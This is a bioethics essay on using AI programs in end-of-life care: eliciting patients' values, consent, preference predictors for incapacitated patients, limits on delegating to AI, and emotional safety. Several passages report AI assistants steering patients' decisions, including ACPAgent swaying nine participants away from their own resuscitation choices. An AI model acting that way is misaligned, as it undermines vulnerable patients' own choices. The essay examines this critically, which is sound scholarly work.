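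Doctors steer patients too, and patients rarely notice. But people with a serious illness usually meet several clinicians, whose biases vary. Zohny and colleagues call this a kind of natural lottery, which they admit is unfair but which may keep patients from getting stuck in one way of thinking. A program used throughout a hospital would have the same bias with every patient. They also cite the complaint that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how long patients would live rather than how well they would live, a value judgement that looked like a medical fact.

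If a hospital compares the choices of patients who used the program with those of patients who did not, a difference does not show that the program steered anyone. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* points out that a program that helps people think more clearly ought to change their choices. Agreement with a program is ambiguous too. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained a program to make resuscitation decisions for them in five scenarios, and they agreed with it in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). The program may have learned their preferences, or they may have gone along with its choices. Checking for steering therefore also requires looking at what the program told people and what it left out.

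### The patient nobody asks

The strongest reply is that skipping the conversation also influences the care a patient receives. In an emergency, a patient who never had the conversation may get whatever the hospital does by default, or what her relatives guess she would want, and Sim and colleagues cite research in which such guesses are wrong about a third of the time. Even a slightly slanted question probably gives her more say than no question.

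PreCare, which Hsu and colleagues built, is a good test of this reply. It is a website for advance care planning with three assistants that run on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The first interviews users about their values, with questions modelled on those of social workers. It scores each answer for relevance, appropriateness and content, and asks a follow-up question when the score is low. The second answers medical questions from a database that four doctors checked, and displays 33 common questions in an order that doctors chose. The third goes through the consequences of a decision before the user makes it, including the effects on quality of life, cost and the burden on carers.

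The designers worried that the first assistant might steer people's choices, so they limited it to feedback and questions. Doctors and social workers checked that the information favoured no option. A researcher watched the sessions remotely, and a doctor reviewed the transcripts for errors and bias but never had to correct anything.

Twelve people first tried the whole site, taking about 40 minutes on average, and rated it easy to use. Another 12, aged 26 to 73, then used versions with and without the assistants. They wrote 358 words on average with the assistants and 88 without. Eleven of the 12 preferred the version with assistants, and the group rated it significantly better for exploring values, for knowledge and for confidence in their decisions.

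That is decent evidence that an assistant draws more out of people than a web form does, but not that the decisions were more truly their own. Hsu and colleagues compared PreCare with the same site without its assistants, not with a nurse, and measured people's impressions. Confidence is also a poor guide to autonomy. One participant lost confidence because the assistants made them realise how little they understood, which may have been a gain. Others described some pressure. Someone in the first group answered every question despite the skip button, because they felt bad ignoring a website that had replied to them. A participant in the second group said the assistant made them want to respond quickly, with less time to think.

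One user learned from PreCare that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. They said they would probably have accepted all treatments without the assistants, but refused them all after reading the answers carefully. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, this looks like an autonomous choice, because a relevant fact improved the person's understanding. But a Taiwanese advance decision also covers ventilators, blood products, antibiotics for severe infection and feeding tubes, and the failure rate of resuscitation is no reason to refuse antibiotics. The other answers may have given the person good reasons for refusing these too, though a clinician should still ask about each treatment before relying on the decision.

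The reply therefore defeats the case for banning AI that asks about values, at least where nobody else will ask. It does not show that a program should suggest answers, or that its record should stand without a person checking it. A doctor who sees an empty record at least knows to ask the patient or the family, whereas a slanted record may stop the doctor from asking. The argument is also weaker where a nurse is available, because the program then replaces a conversation with a person. PreCare's users were not dying, and Hsu and colleagues leave the study of people close to death, for whom consent is hardest, to future research.

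### Consent from a frightened, breathless patient

Suppose a nurse holds out a tablet to the breathless patient from the emergency department and asks whether she would like to talk to it about her care. She nods. Her nod is probably only assent, though it may satisfy the hospital's rules. She is short of oxygen and terrified, and she depends on the person holding the tablet. To authorise the conversation, she would need to understand that a program is asking the questions and that a doctor may use her answers to decide whether to put a tube down her throat.

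Emanuel and Emanuel accept paternalism in an emergency, when taking the time to get consent might do irreversible harm. This exception does not cover AI conversations, because nobody needs to start one to save a patient's life.

This may be her last chance to speak before she is intubated, but whoever intubates her has to be at the bedside, so a person can ask about her wishes. A doctor can ask one short question and watch her face while she answers. She may also still be able to name a surrogate. Using the tablet is easier to defend once oxygen and medicine have calmed her, or months earlier in a clinic. Even then, staff should check that she understands what she is agreeing to, and go over her answers again when she feels better.

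### A patient who asks "Am I dying?"

A man discussing his values with an AI program asks it whether he is dying. He may want the truth or be hoping to hear "no".

The Council of Europe, in *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship*, lists both a right to know and a right not to know. Although autonomy requires understanding, a patient can autonomously decline information if he understands roughly what he is giving up. He might prefer to spend his last months without knowing how long he has, and let his daughter hear the details. This extends Faden and Beauchamp's view that a patient may autonomously authorise a doctor to make all the decisions.

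For *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 trainee family doctors in Canada about an imagined AI that could predict how many weeks a patient had left. The trainees welcomed the idea but insisted that patients should decide whether to use it. One said that knowing how much time is left "has to be the patient's choice". Some feared that the knowledge would harm people, especially early in an illness.

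There is also a strong case for telling the patient. In *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) use Jeremy Bentham's method of comparing pleasures and pains to weigh up telling a patient that death is imminent. They put the intensity of the pain at −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, but they could not score its duration, partly because a patient who is not told may grow more bewildered as he gets worse, and lose trust in his doctor. They say the numbers are only illustrative. Their point about uncertainty is more useful here. This man learns little about his own year from hearing that half of patients with a diagnosis are alive after a year, and he needs someone who can explain that.

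If the program changes the subject, a patient may conclude that the answer is yes, and he may take a soothing phrase to mean no. It would be better for the program to say that it cannot answer, offer to fetch a clinician who can talk about it, and leave him free to decline. The program should use the same words with everyone who asks, because offering a doctor only to patients with a poor prognosis would reveal the prognosis. It is safer still to keep the prognosis out of the program altogether, so that the program cannot disclose it by accident.

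The same problem can arise before anyone asks a question. If only patients whom software had identified as likely to die soon were offered a tablet that asks about dying, some would work out why. Offering it to everyone on a ward, or everyone above a certain age, better protects the right not to know, even though many will not need it.

### A patient who will not talk to a machine

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Their reasons were the doctor's role in helping patients form and act on their values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable concern about how the spread of AI will affect society. They were writing about software that analyses illness, but the first reason applies even more directly to software that asks people how they want to die. If patients form their values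 in conversation, they have a strong interest in choosing whether to have that conversation with a person or an AI.

A patient does not need to justify refusing to talk with an AI about her death. She would not have to defend refusing a treatment, and this conversation is at least as personal. If she says "I'm not discussing this with a computer," she may underestimate the program, but she understands well enough what she is turning down, provided somebody has told her that it is a computer.

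If a patient refuses to discuss her goals of care with an AI, staff could easily note that she "declined to discuss goals of care", and a doctor who read that months later would think she had not wanted to talk. The record should make clear that she refused only the AI. Stoljar describes a group of relational theorists, among them Joseph Raz, for whom autonomy depends on having a sufficient range of meaningful options. By that standard, a right to refuse AI does little for a patient's autonomy if the hospital offers no other way to have the conversation.

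Some patients will prefer to talk to a program. Zohny and colleagues cite a study of health interviews in which people who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves. A hospital can respect both preferences by having a nurse talk to patients who refuse the program, and this may take little staff time. If 1,000 patients a year were offered the program and one in ten refused, a 15-minute conversation with each would take a nurse 25 hours a year, plus preparation and notes.

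## Whether AI may speak for patients who can no longer decide

Suppose the doctor had to intubate the breathless patient before anyone could ask what she wanted. Two days later she is unconscious on a ventilator with failing kidneys, and the doctor asks her son whether to start dialysis. Substituted judgement requires him to choose what she would have chosen, but she left no advance directive or record of a serious illness conversation, so he has to guess. Some ethicists want a preference predictor to help him, and a few would let software decide in his place.

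### How often surrogates guess right

The most widely cited estimate is that surrogates correctly predict a patient's treatment choices 68% of the time. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), which pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Researchers described an imaginary situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked the patient whether they would want a particular treatment. The surrogate separately predicted the patient's answer. In the studies listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, accuracy ranges from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

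Surrogates make these errors partly because they project their own preferences onto the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and then predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they did. A son who would want every possible treatment for himself may sincerely report that his mother would want it too.

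In the pooled studies, surrogates were no more accurate when patients had chosen them or had talked with them beforehand. Talking may still help, however. The dementia review lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher.

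These figures all come from hypothetical cases, because an unconscious patient cannot say whether a prediction was right. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suspect that real surrogates do worse because they are grieving and under stress. They also report that doctors predict patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates do, so handing the decision to the doctor would not help.

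### A program that is right 85% of the time and knows nothing

Advocates of predictors often describe surrogates as barely better than chance, which seems to mean 50% on a yes-or-no question. That baseline can be misleading because patients do not choose at random, and in some situations nearly all of them want the same thing.

Suppose that 85% of people would refuse resuscitation in a given state, say a permanent coma. A program that always answers "refuse" will agree with 85% of them without knowing anything about anyone. Compare it with surrogates who are right 80% of the time, whichever answer the patient would have given. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

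| | Right about the 850 who would refuse | Right about the 150 who would accept | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always answers "refuse" | 850 | 0 | 85% |
| Surrogates | 680 | 120 | 80% |

The program makes fewer mistakes than the surrogates, 150 against 200. But all 150 of its mistakes would deny resuscitation to people who wanted it. The surrogates would wrongly withhold it from 30 people and give it to 170 who did not want it. Anyone who thinks wrongly withholding resuscitation is at least one and a half times as bad as wrongly giving it should prefer the surrogates, despite their lower score.

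Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to correct for this problem. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The program's observed and expected agreement are both 0.85, so its kappa is 0. The surrogates answer "refuse" for 710 of the 1,000 patients, so their expected agreement is 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 0.29 ≈ 0.65, and their kappa is about 0.43.

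Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if the treatment offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. On scenarios from earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68% that surrogates averaged across all the scenarios in those studies, probably because the researchers had to leave out harder ones.

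Surrogates' knowledge of the patient did not raise their score above that of a rule of thumb, so a predictor's high score may only mean that the questions were easy. The rule also fails the same people every time. In one American survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong about the rest, and members of some cultural and religious groups are more likely than the general population to be among them.

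### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues thought that their rule would improve if it took account of who the patient was. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, worked out how to build such a predictor:

1. Researchers survey a representative sample of adults, with roughly 110 to 130 questions. Most of these concern the person, including age, religion, health, attitudes to death and experience of hospitals.
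2. Each person also considers 10 to 20 scenarios in which they have lost capacity. A scenario specifies how impaired they are, how burdensome the treatment is, what might result, how likely each result is and how long it would last. They say whether they would want the treatment, and how strongly.
3. Researchers fit a statistical model that links the characteristics to the choices.
4. When a patient loses capacity, and neither her wishes nor the best treatment is clear, the clinician enters her characteristics and situation. The model estimates how likely she is to have wanted the treatment.
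5. The surrogate and the clinician weigh this estimate with everything else they know.

The son of an unconscious woman might learn, for example, that about 70% of people like his mother would refuse dialysis in her condition. Rid and Wendler hoped that this information would also relieve him, since at least a third of surrogates find deciding for a patient distressing, and those who feel sure of the patient's wishes tend to suffer less. They also saw that it could backfire if he had felt sure his mother wanted dialysis, because it would give him an estimate of the chance that he was wrong.

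They identify two weaknesses in the data. The son has to supply some of his mother's characteristics, and he may describe her as more religious than she was because he is religious himself. The survey may also miss people who refuse to think about incapacity, who are the most likely to leave no instructions.

A more fundamental objection is that facts about other people are the wrong kind of evidence. If his mother could decide, she would think about her grandchildren, her fear of machines or her faith, not about what most women of her age and education choose. Critics such as the philosopher Stephen John argue that a decision made on her behalf should rest only on considerations she would have taken into account.

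That standard is too strict for human surrogates. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) counters it with the example of a surrogate who correctly reports a patient's wish from a recent conversation without understanding the reasons for it. Few people would say that this surrogate had failed to respect the patient. But the surrogate heard the wish from the patient, whereas a population predictor infers it from other people's answers. The example therefore supports acting without knowing the patient's reasons more than it supports relying on such a predictor.

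In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) accept the objection for the sake of argument, in a form they consider implausibly strong. They argue that predictors could still help with decisions about a patient's best interests, which are common in intensive care. These decisions don't depend on reconstructing the patient's own reasoning, so evidence about other people seems less out of place. Knowing what most people in her condition would tolerate gives a reasonable clue to what is good for her, probably a better one than a tired doctor's impression. But it is only a clue, because people can want treatment that does them little good.

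### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised predictor largely to meet the objection about impersonal evidence. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state since a cardiac arrest six months earlier. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population predictor might show that most young women like her would refuse it. Earp and colleagues want a system that could identify S as someone who would accept it.

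Building an AI to speak for a patient who can no longer decide would start with collecting text by or about her: emails, blog posts, medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and perhaps her browsing and shopping history. Her own answers to questions about treatment, given while she still had capacity, would be better than these. Her family could fill some gaps. Ideally, she would have given permission in advance; otherwise, her surrogate would decide whether to allow it. Earp and colleagues take no position on what to do if nobody consented.

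Developers would then fine-tune a language model on this material, repeating medical records more often than shopping lists. The result would be something like a "digital psychological twin" of S. Doctors could ask it which treatment she would choose, how certain she would be, and how much say she would want her husband and parents to have.

Earp and colleagues had not built such a system when they proposed it, and in early 2026 they were still working on a prototype. The closest thing to a test came from two of their critics, Starke and Jox, who built a predictor with other machine-learning methods and reached up to 70.6% accuracy. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 averaged 70.5%. These scores are close to the 68% for surrogates, but without a majority rule's score on the same questions, we can't tell how much either system learned about individuals.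 GPT-4 may have learned something, because its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten before levelling off.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor fails whatever the patient wrote. (P4 is short for personalised patient preference predictor.) The argument runs as follows:

1. Either the patient's messages and records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, or they do not.
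2. If they do, the family and doctors can read that evidence themselves. Training a model on it strips away the date, the person she was writing to, and whether she was joking. The predictor is therefore unnecessary, and worse than the original.
3. If they do not, the model falls back on patterns in the general text it first learned from. Suppose that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films also tend to refuse life support. The model might predict that S would refuse because she did both.
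4. In that case the model is only a population predictor again, and a misleading one, because its answer sounds like her.

Marchegiani proposes a retriever instead. It would search everything the patient had written and quote the passages relevant to the decision, each with its date and source. It would sort them by whether they support or oppose the treatment, and the family and clinicians would decide what they mean.

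The weak point is the first step. Most evidence about a person falls between an explicit statement about dialysis and a taste for horror films. S may have written hundreds of messages about hating dependence, admiring a disabled cousin or wanting more time with her husband. None of them settles what she would want. An old friend who had lived through all of it might still have a good idea, even if the friend could not quote a sentence to support it. Earp and colleagues think a language model could find this kind of pattern, since it might learn the general structure of someone's preferences and not just their answers to particular questions.

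Researchers could test this by comparing a model trained on a person's writing with the same model without that training, and with a rule that gives the majority answer. If the writing did not improve the predictions, Marchegiani would be right about ordinary patients. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that argument alone cannot decide such questions. They suggest testing predictors on competent people's answers to imaginary cases, and on patients close to losing capacity. Some of those patients would recover and could say whether the prediction was right, though illness may have changed their minds.

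They also point to a study in which a model using interview data predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani replies that the researchers gave that model the interview transcript to read, which is quite different from training it on someone's writing. If a model needs the transcript to do this well, one that has only learned the person's style will probably do worse. This seems right, and it favours a predictor that reads and cites the evidence over one that imitates the person.

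A retriever also has risks. It selects which passages the family sees, and a single bitter message about hospitals, quoted word for word, could influence them more than it should. But the family can at least see that it is one message from a bad week nine years ago. They cannot judge a confident answer in S's own style this way, and Earp and colleagues themselves warn that a model can sound equally certain whether or not it has good evidence.

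### What the 86.7% agreement with ACPAgent means

The figure that supporters quote most favourably comes from Sim and colleagues, whose participants trained a program to make resuscitation decisions for them. The program, ACPAgent, ran on GPT-4o. In four workshops, 15 people aged 41 to 68 chose the activities and goals that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios:

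- a treatable emergency, such as an infection
- incurable cancer with one to two years to live
- being bedbound after chemotherapy
- long dependence and a move to a nursing home
- the last weeks of life, with relatives who disagree

In each scenario, participants first made their own choice about resuscitation. ACPAgent then gave its recommendation and reasons, and participants said whether it matched what they wanted. The software added their latest answers to its next prompt, but nobody trained a model on their writing.

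The 86.7% is a share of decisions, not of participants. It is easy to misread because Sim and colleagues also report 86.7% for the 13 of 15 participants who had already come across advance care planning.

The figure also includes decisions in which people agreed with ACPAgent only after reading its reasons. In 19 of the 75 decisions, ACPAgent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and in nine of those the participant then said the recommendation was what they wanted. ACPAgent matched people's first choices in 56 of the 75 decisions, or 74.7%.

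The base rate makes this result even less impressive. Most participants wanted resuscitation in the first two scenarios and refused it in the last three. A program that gave everyone the majority answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 first choices (70.7%). ACPAgent matched three more, after asking each person in detail about their values. The comparison slightly favors the majority answers because they come from the same 15 people, but it still gives little evidence that the program understood individuals.

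The most interesting result is that nine people changed their minds. One participant thought the program had expressed feelings she could not put into words, and perhaps these nine also recognised a better version of their own view. Another complained that it was "very agreeable" and should have been more critical, which suggests that it did not always push people. The participants were awake and could reject what it told them, but an unconscious patient can't. The same recommendation would go to her doctor as her wish, and nobody could say that she had chosen the opposite.

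National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* cites the 86.7% as early evidence for a new version of the personalised predictor, but doesn't mention the changes of mind. The new version is a "patient co-pilot" that presents people with scenarios, shows which of their values lie behind each suggestion and points out inconsistencies. This proposal is much easier to defend than the original because the patient is there to correct the co-pilot.

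### Whether a correct guess respects the patient's autonomy

Annoni (2025) argues that substituted judgement does not get its moral force from respect for autonomy, an objection that would apply even to an AI that always predicted patients' choices correctly. Faden and Beauchamp's account of autonomy gives one reason to think so, because it requires the patient to authorise what happens. An unconscious woman cannot do this. If her son correctly guesses that she would refuse dialysis, she gets the outcome she would have chosen, but she has not authorised it.

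Earp and colleagues reply that this departs from the standard view, on which deciding by a patient's earlier values respects the autonomy she used to have. They add that even people who put family harmony first usually give those values some weight. That is enough to justify trying to guess correctly what she would have wanted, whether or not doing so counts as respecting her autonomy. The objection applies to the son as much as to the software, so it gives no reason to prefer him. But it does weaken the claim that a predictor would give patients more control simply by being more accurate.

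A post on a BMJ blog defends predictors on other grounds, because they may honour the patient's identity and relieve surrogates of some of their burden. Both aims are sensible, but so far there is little evidence that predictors ease that burden.

Patients can also decide how their wishes are predicted. Some would hate a program reading their old posts, while others would rather spare their children the decision. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often do not know what the patient wants. They therefore want to ask people in advance whether to use a predictor, what it may read and how much weight its prediction should have. Someone who answers these questions with understanding has authorised the method, even if she never considered a specific treatment such as dialysis.

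*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, goes further and imagines patients who appoint a chatbot as their agent in an advance directive. The chatbot might be a companion that has learned about the patient over years, or a system that has learned nothing about the patient's values. Appointing a system with no knowledge of those values looks more like refusing to decide than trying to have one's wishes followed, though a patient may still be entitled to do it.

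But a patient who can be asked about predictors can also be asked about treatment. Funer and Hempeler argue in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice* that even a highly accurate prediction respects autonomy less than a deliberate statement does, and that enthusiasm for predictors should not distract from using AI to help people make such statements. A predictor could also fill in a draft advance directive for the person to correct, an idea that Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style. The draft becomes the person's own decision if they agree after reading it, not just clicking through it. Sim and colleagues found that people accepted the program's view in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted their choice, so someone should ask the person why they agree.

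### Four layers of delegation

Song divides what a hospital might hand over to a chatbot into four layers:

1. Information support, such as explaining what dialysis involves.
2. Preference elicitation, such as asking a patient what matters to her.
3. Moral reasoning, which means working out what ought to be done.
4. Surrogate authority, which means making the decision for her.

Song would allow chatbots to provide information and elicit preferences under strict governance, but never to do moral reasoning or hold surrogate authority. A surrogate has a duty to act in the patient's interests, has a relationship with her, and is accountable to institutions for the decisions made. The role requires legal standing, humility in interpreting what she wanted, and the ability to bear responsibility. Song's main objection is that a chatbot has none of these, however accurate it is.

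In the University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test*, researchers asked five chatbots whether a chatbot could be a surrogate. Four rejected the idea, and the fifth changed the subject. Kenneth Goodman, the ethicist on the team, was more open to it. He thought a chatbot might qualify if it could convey the patient's likely wishes and not just its own opinion.

Goodman's point is fair when the surrogate is only a messenger. If the unconscious woman had told her son last month that she would never accept dialysis, he would only have to repeat it, and a recording would do as well. The case is different if she said it ten years ago, after watching her brother go through years of dialysis, and her doctors now think two weeks of it might get her home. Somebody has to decide whether her remark covers this situation. If her son decides, the doctor can question him, he can take time to think, and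 an ethics committee can intervene if he seems to be acting in his own interest. These are good reasons to keep surrogate authority with a person.

Song's case for excluding moral reasoning is harder to apply, because Song accepts that chatbots may help to "prepare, clarify, document, and structure human deliberation". A program that lays out the reasons for and against dialysis structures deliberation but also does a fair amount of moral reasoning. A more workable limit would be that a program may set out considerations but should not say which outweigh the others.

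Preference predictors do not fit neatly into any of the four layers. Elicitation needs a patient who can answer, and predictors are used when the patient cannot. An estimate that 70% of people similar to a patient would refuse treatment is information for her son. Presenting the same estimate as "I would refuse", in her manner of speaking, comes close to exercising authority even if he signs the form, because few sons would feel able to overrule it.

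The limit on AI deciding for patients is hardest to defend for people who have nobody to decide for them. Six of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants could not name a person they would trust to do so. The Medical Futility Blog (2026) announced a conference talk on using "robot surrogates" to guide and make decisions for such patients. The usual alternative is a doctor, a committee or a court-appointed guardian who has never spoken to the patient. One workshop participant said she would trust the program before the doctor. A prediction of what the patient would want may well be the best evidence available, and it would be perverse to ignore it. But a guardian can use that prediction too. The argument supports giving strangers better information about the patient, but it does not show that the program should decide in their place.

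In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a program to predict what a patient would want. The other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. Many thought that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made, which is hard to reconcile with substituted judgement. Surrogates also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictors might be biased against minorities. Both fears have some basis. Where most people would refuse treatment, a program that always predicts refusal will be right most of the time and save money, but all its mistakes will affect people who wanted to be treated.

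## Emotional safety: what it asks for and how it can fail

Rahman and colleagues worry about emotional safety because what a program says can upset a conscious patient, but they do not define the term. *Exploring Emotional Safety and Harm Among Hospitalized Patients* (Khan, Muhammad and colleagues, 2025) describes its meaning in hospital care as ambiguous. A workable definition can draw on what patients say about feeling safe, research into the harm that disrespect does, and the practice of people who care for trauma survivors.

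### Feeling safe and being safe

Khan and colleagues held group discussions with 25 patients and interviewed 15 doctors and nurses at public teaching hospitals in Peshawar, Pakistan. The patients complained about bills, paperwork and delays, but also about staff who told them nothing. One said the doctor wrote something on paper and left. A woman remembered crying in pain while nobody tried to comfort her. Another did not know whom to call if something went wrong after she left hospital.

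*Barriers and facilitators to feeling safe for inpatients* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 qualitative studies and grouped the findings under control, responsible staff, dignity and stability. Patients felt safer when they understood their treatment and had a say in it, and when staff responded to them. Seven of the 16 studies took place on psychiatric wards, where patients also fear one another. But *Perception of feeling safe perioperatively*, which analyses research on surgical patients, identifies similar factors, namely participation, control and presence.

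Emotional safety cannot be defined only as feeling safe, because people can feel safe when they are not. Someone may be at ease with a program that is telling them comforting falsehoods. The definition also needs to specify what counts as harm.

Sokol-Hessner, Folcarelli and Sands (2015) argued in *Emotional harm from disrespect* that hospitals neglect one kind of preventable harm, the harm to a patient's dignity that comes from failing to show enough respect for the patient as a person. Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating emotional harm for patients* lists one of their examples, a sensitive conversation held without enough privacy. ED GOAL-AI talked to people about dying through a tablet's loudspeaker in an emergency department, and even if they had worn headphones, others nearby could have heard their replies.

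A program can terrify someone with a polite mistake, so disrespect is not the only source of emotional harm. *Identifying hazards for psychological harm in cancer care using incident reports* takes a broader view, in which preventable psychological harm comes from care that falls short of the patient-centred standard. The harm need not amount to an illness. According to *Patient Safety and the Question of Dignitary Harms*, patients in one study of primary care reported psychological harms far more often than physical or economic ones. The psychological harms included anger, a sense of violation, anxiety about their health and less trust in clinicians.

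Trauma-informed care adds the patient's freedom to stop. Staff who practise it assume that anyone they meet may have lived through violence, abuse or a terrifying illness, and they try not to repeat what made it traumatic, such as surprise or loss of control. They explain what will happen next, ask permission, offer choices and let people stop without giving a reason. A woman who once woke up on a ventilator, unable to speak, may find a routine question about ventilators unbearable, and she should be able to stop a conversation with an AI without explaining why.

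Emotional safety is protection from avoidable emotional harm during and after a conversation, with freedom to speak, stay silent or stop. The definition is limited to avoidable harm because the news that one is dying hurts however well someone delivers it. What counts as avoidable can change. Folcarelli and Sokol-Hessner recall that hospitals not so long ago accepted some infections from central lines, the tubes that staff place in large veins, as inevitable. They now consider these infections almost completely preventable. The definition includes the time after a conversation because a hospital may do harm by leaving someone alone with the feelings it stirred up.

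### Safe conversations can hurt

A conversation can be emotionally safe without being comfortable. A man who learns from his doctor that he may have only months to live will probably cry, but the conversation may still be safe if he wanted to know, the doctor stayed with him and he understands what happens next. A program that steered every conversation back to happy memories would be more comfortable, but would leave him alone with the question he wanted to ask.

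Emotional safety is also different from satisfaction. In Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Embracing Respect and Dignity as The Next Frontier in Preventing Patient Harm* (2018), Sokol-Hessner says that most earlier work focused on preventing physical harm and improving satisfaction, and so overlooked emotional, psychological, social and financial harm. Satisfaction depends partly on expectations, so someone who expects little of an AI may be quite satisfied with one that ignored her tears.

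Management researchers use the similar phrase "psychological safety" for teams whose members can admit mistakes or raise worries without fear of humiliation. This mainly protects staff, though patients benefit when a junior nurse feels able to say that a new tablet computer is upsetting people. Clinical safety concerns injuries caused by care, for example by a wrong dose. An overheard conversation about dying may compromise emotional safety without causing clinical harm, but the two kinds of safety overlap when a weeping patient says that she wants to end her life.

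### How a program can do harm

Some people are not ready to talk about dying on the day someone asks. A skilled clinician asks permission and accepts "not today" without taking it as a permanent refusal. Readiness can grow with time and patience. *Effect of motivational interviewing to promote advance care planning* reports a randomised trial with 204 people newly referred to palliative care. One group had three home visits that used motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for acting. Three months later, their readiness to appoint someone to make decisions for them had improved more than in the group without visits.

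To match the clinician, a program would have to ask permission again at each difficult subject and remember the answer. ED GOAL-AI's follow-up questions worked against reluctant speakers, because a patient who answers briefly may not want to keep talking. It would be safer to ask whether the patient wants to continue before asking a follow-up question.

An AI system can also fail by missing distress. A clinician who sees a patient's face change or hears a breath catch can stop asking questions, say something like "I can only imagine", which Rahman and colleagues give as an example of what clinicians learn to say, and wait. ED GOAL-AI's language model received only a transcript of the patient's words, so it could not detect the sound of crying. A better system would need to take in tone and breathing, and perhaps facial expression. Developers would have to test it on seriously ill people,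 whose long pauses may come from breathlessness or morphine rather than grief. It would still miss distress in some people, as the staff in Peshawar did, so it should also have a large stop button and someone nearby who can see the patient.

False information can frighten people too. Clinicians also get things wrong, but they can come back, apologise and answer questions. Before language models, designers often prevented invented facts by writing the words in advance. Dockser's *End-of-life chatbot aims to comfort terminally ill patients* describes an agent, built by Timothy Bickmore's group at Northeastern University in Boston, that stuck to a script partly for this reason. A scripted agent can't invent a diagnosis, but it also can't respond to anything its writers didn't foresee. One compromise is to fix the wording of the questions and of anything about the patient's illness, and let the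 language model write only short acknowledgements. If an error still gets through, the system has to alert a person who can correct it that day, both with the patient and in the record.

A program may also raise a painful subject and then end the session. Good clinicians avoid starting a conversation they do not have time to finish, and if they are called away they say when they will be back. Software can stop because the battery runs out or because it has reached the last item on its list. ED GOAL-AI's last question was what would be most important if time became short, and patients then went on to a survey, although research staff were with them. Before ending, a program should tell the patient what will happen to the answers, who will come to talk about them, and when. Ward staff also need a way to see who is in the middle of a conversation without relying on the tablet, so that they can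 tell the patient these things if the program crashes.

A program can do slow harm if it replaces human company. "Days in the hospital feel endless with no one to talk to," one man told Khan and colleagues. A program that answers at any hour would help him. In *A Beta-Prototype Chatbot for Increasing Health Literacy of Patients With Decompensated Cirrhosis*, socially isolated people with liver disease who tried the chatbot, Lucy LiverBot, saw it as a potential companion. The harm would begin if a patient's relatives visited less because he seemed well looked after, or if he stopped telling his wife what he tells the program.

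Bickmore called the Northeastern agent an artifact "designed to pull on our emotional and relational strings". Such a design may help a dying person open up, but it also makes the loss worse if the hospital takes the tablet back. A clinician who finds a patient lonely asks whom he would like to see, then calls a relative, a chaplain or a volunteer. A program could also suggest contacting one of them and, if the patient agrees, tell staff that he talks to it for hours every night. Developers should judge the program by whether he has more contact with people, not by how long he uses it.

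### Three in the morning

Suppose a woman with advanced lung cancer can't sleep. She is on a general ward, and a program on a tablet has offered to go through some questions about her care. The times below are only examples, to show what a handover involves.

- 3:00. The program asks what matters most to her. She says that she will not see her granddaughter start school, and begins to weep. The program drops its remaining questions, says something short that does not claim to know how she feels, and goes quiet.
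- 3:01. It asks whether she would like to sit quietly, carry on or have someone come. She wants someone to come.
- 3:02. The alert goes to the two night nurses. Both are with a man whose blood pressure has collapsed, and neither replies. The program must not tell her that somebody is on the way. It says that it has called the nurses, that they have not answered yet, and that it is now trying someone else.
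- 3:04. The call goes to a nurse who covers several wards by video. While she waits, the program offers to ring her daughter, and does not reopen the subject of her care.
- 3:06. The video nurse answers and stays with her for as long as she wants.
- 3:25. A ward nurse reaches the bedside and already knows what happened, so she does not have to explain it again.
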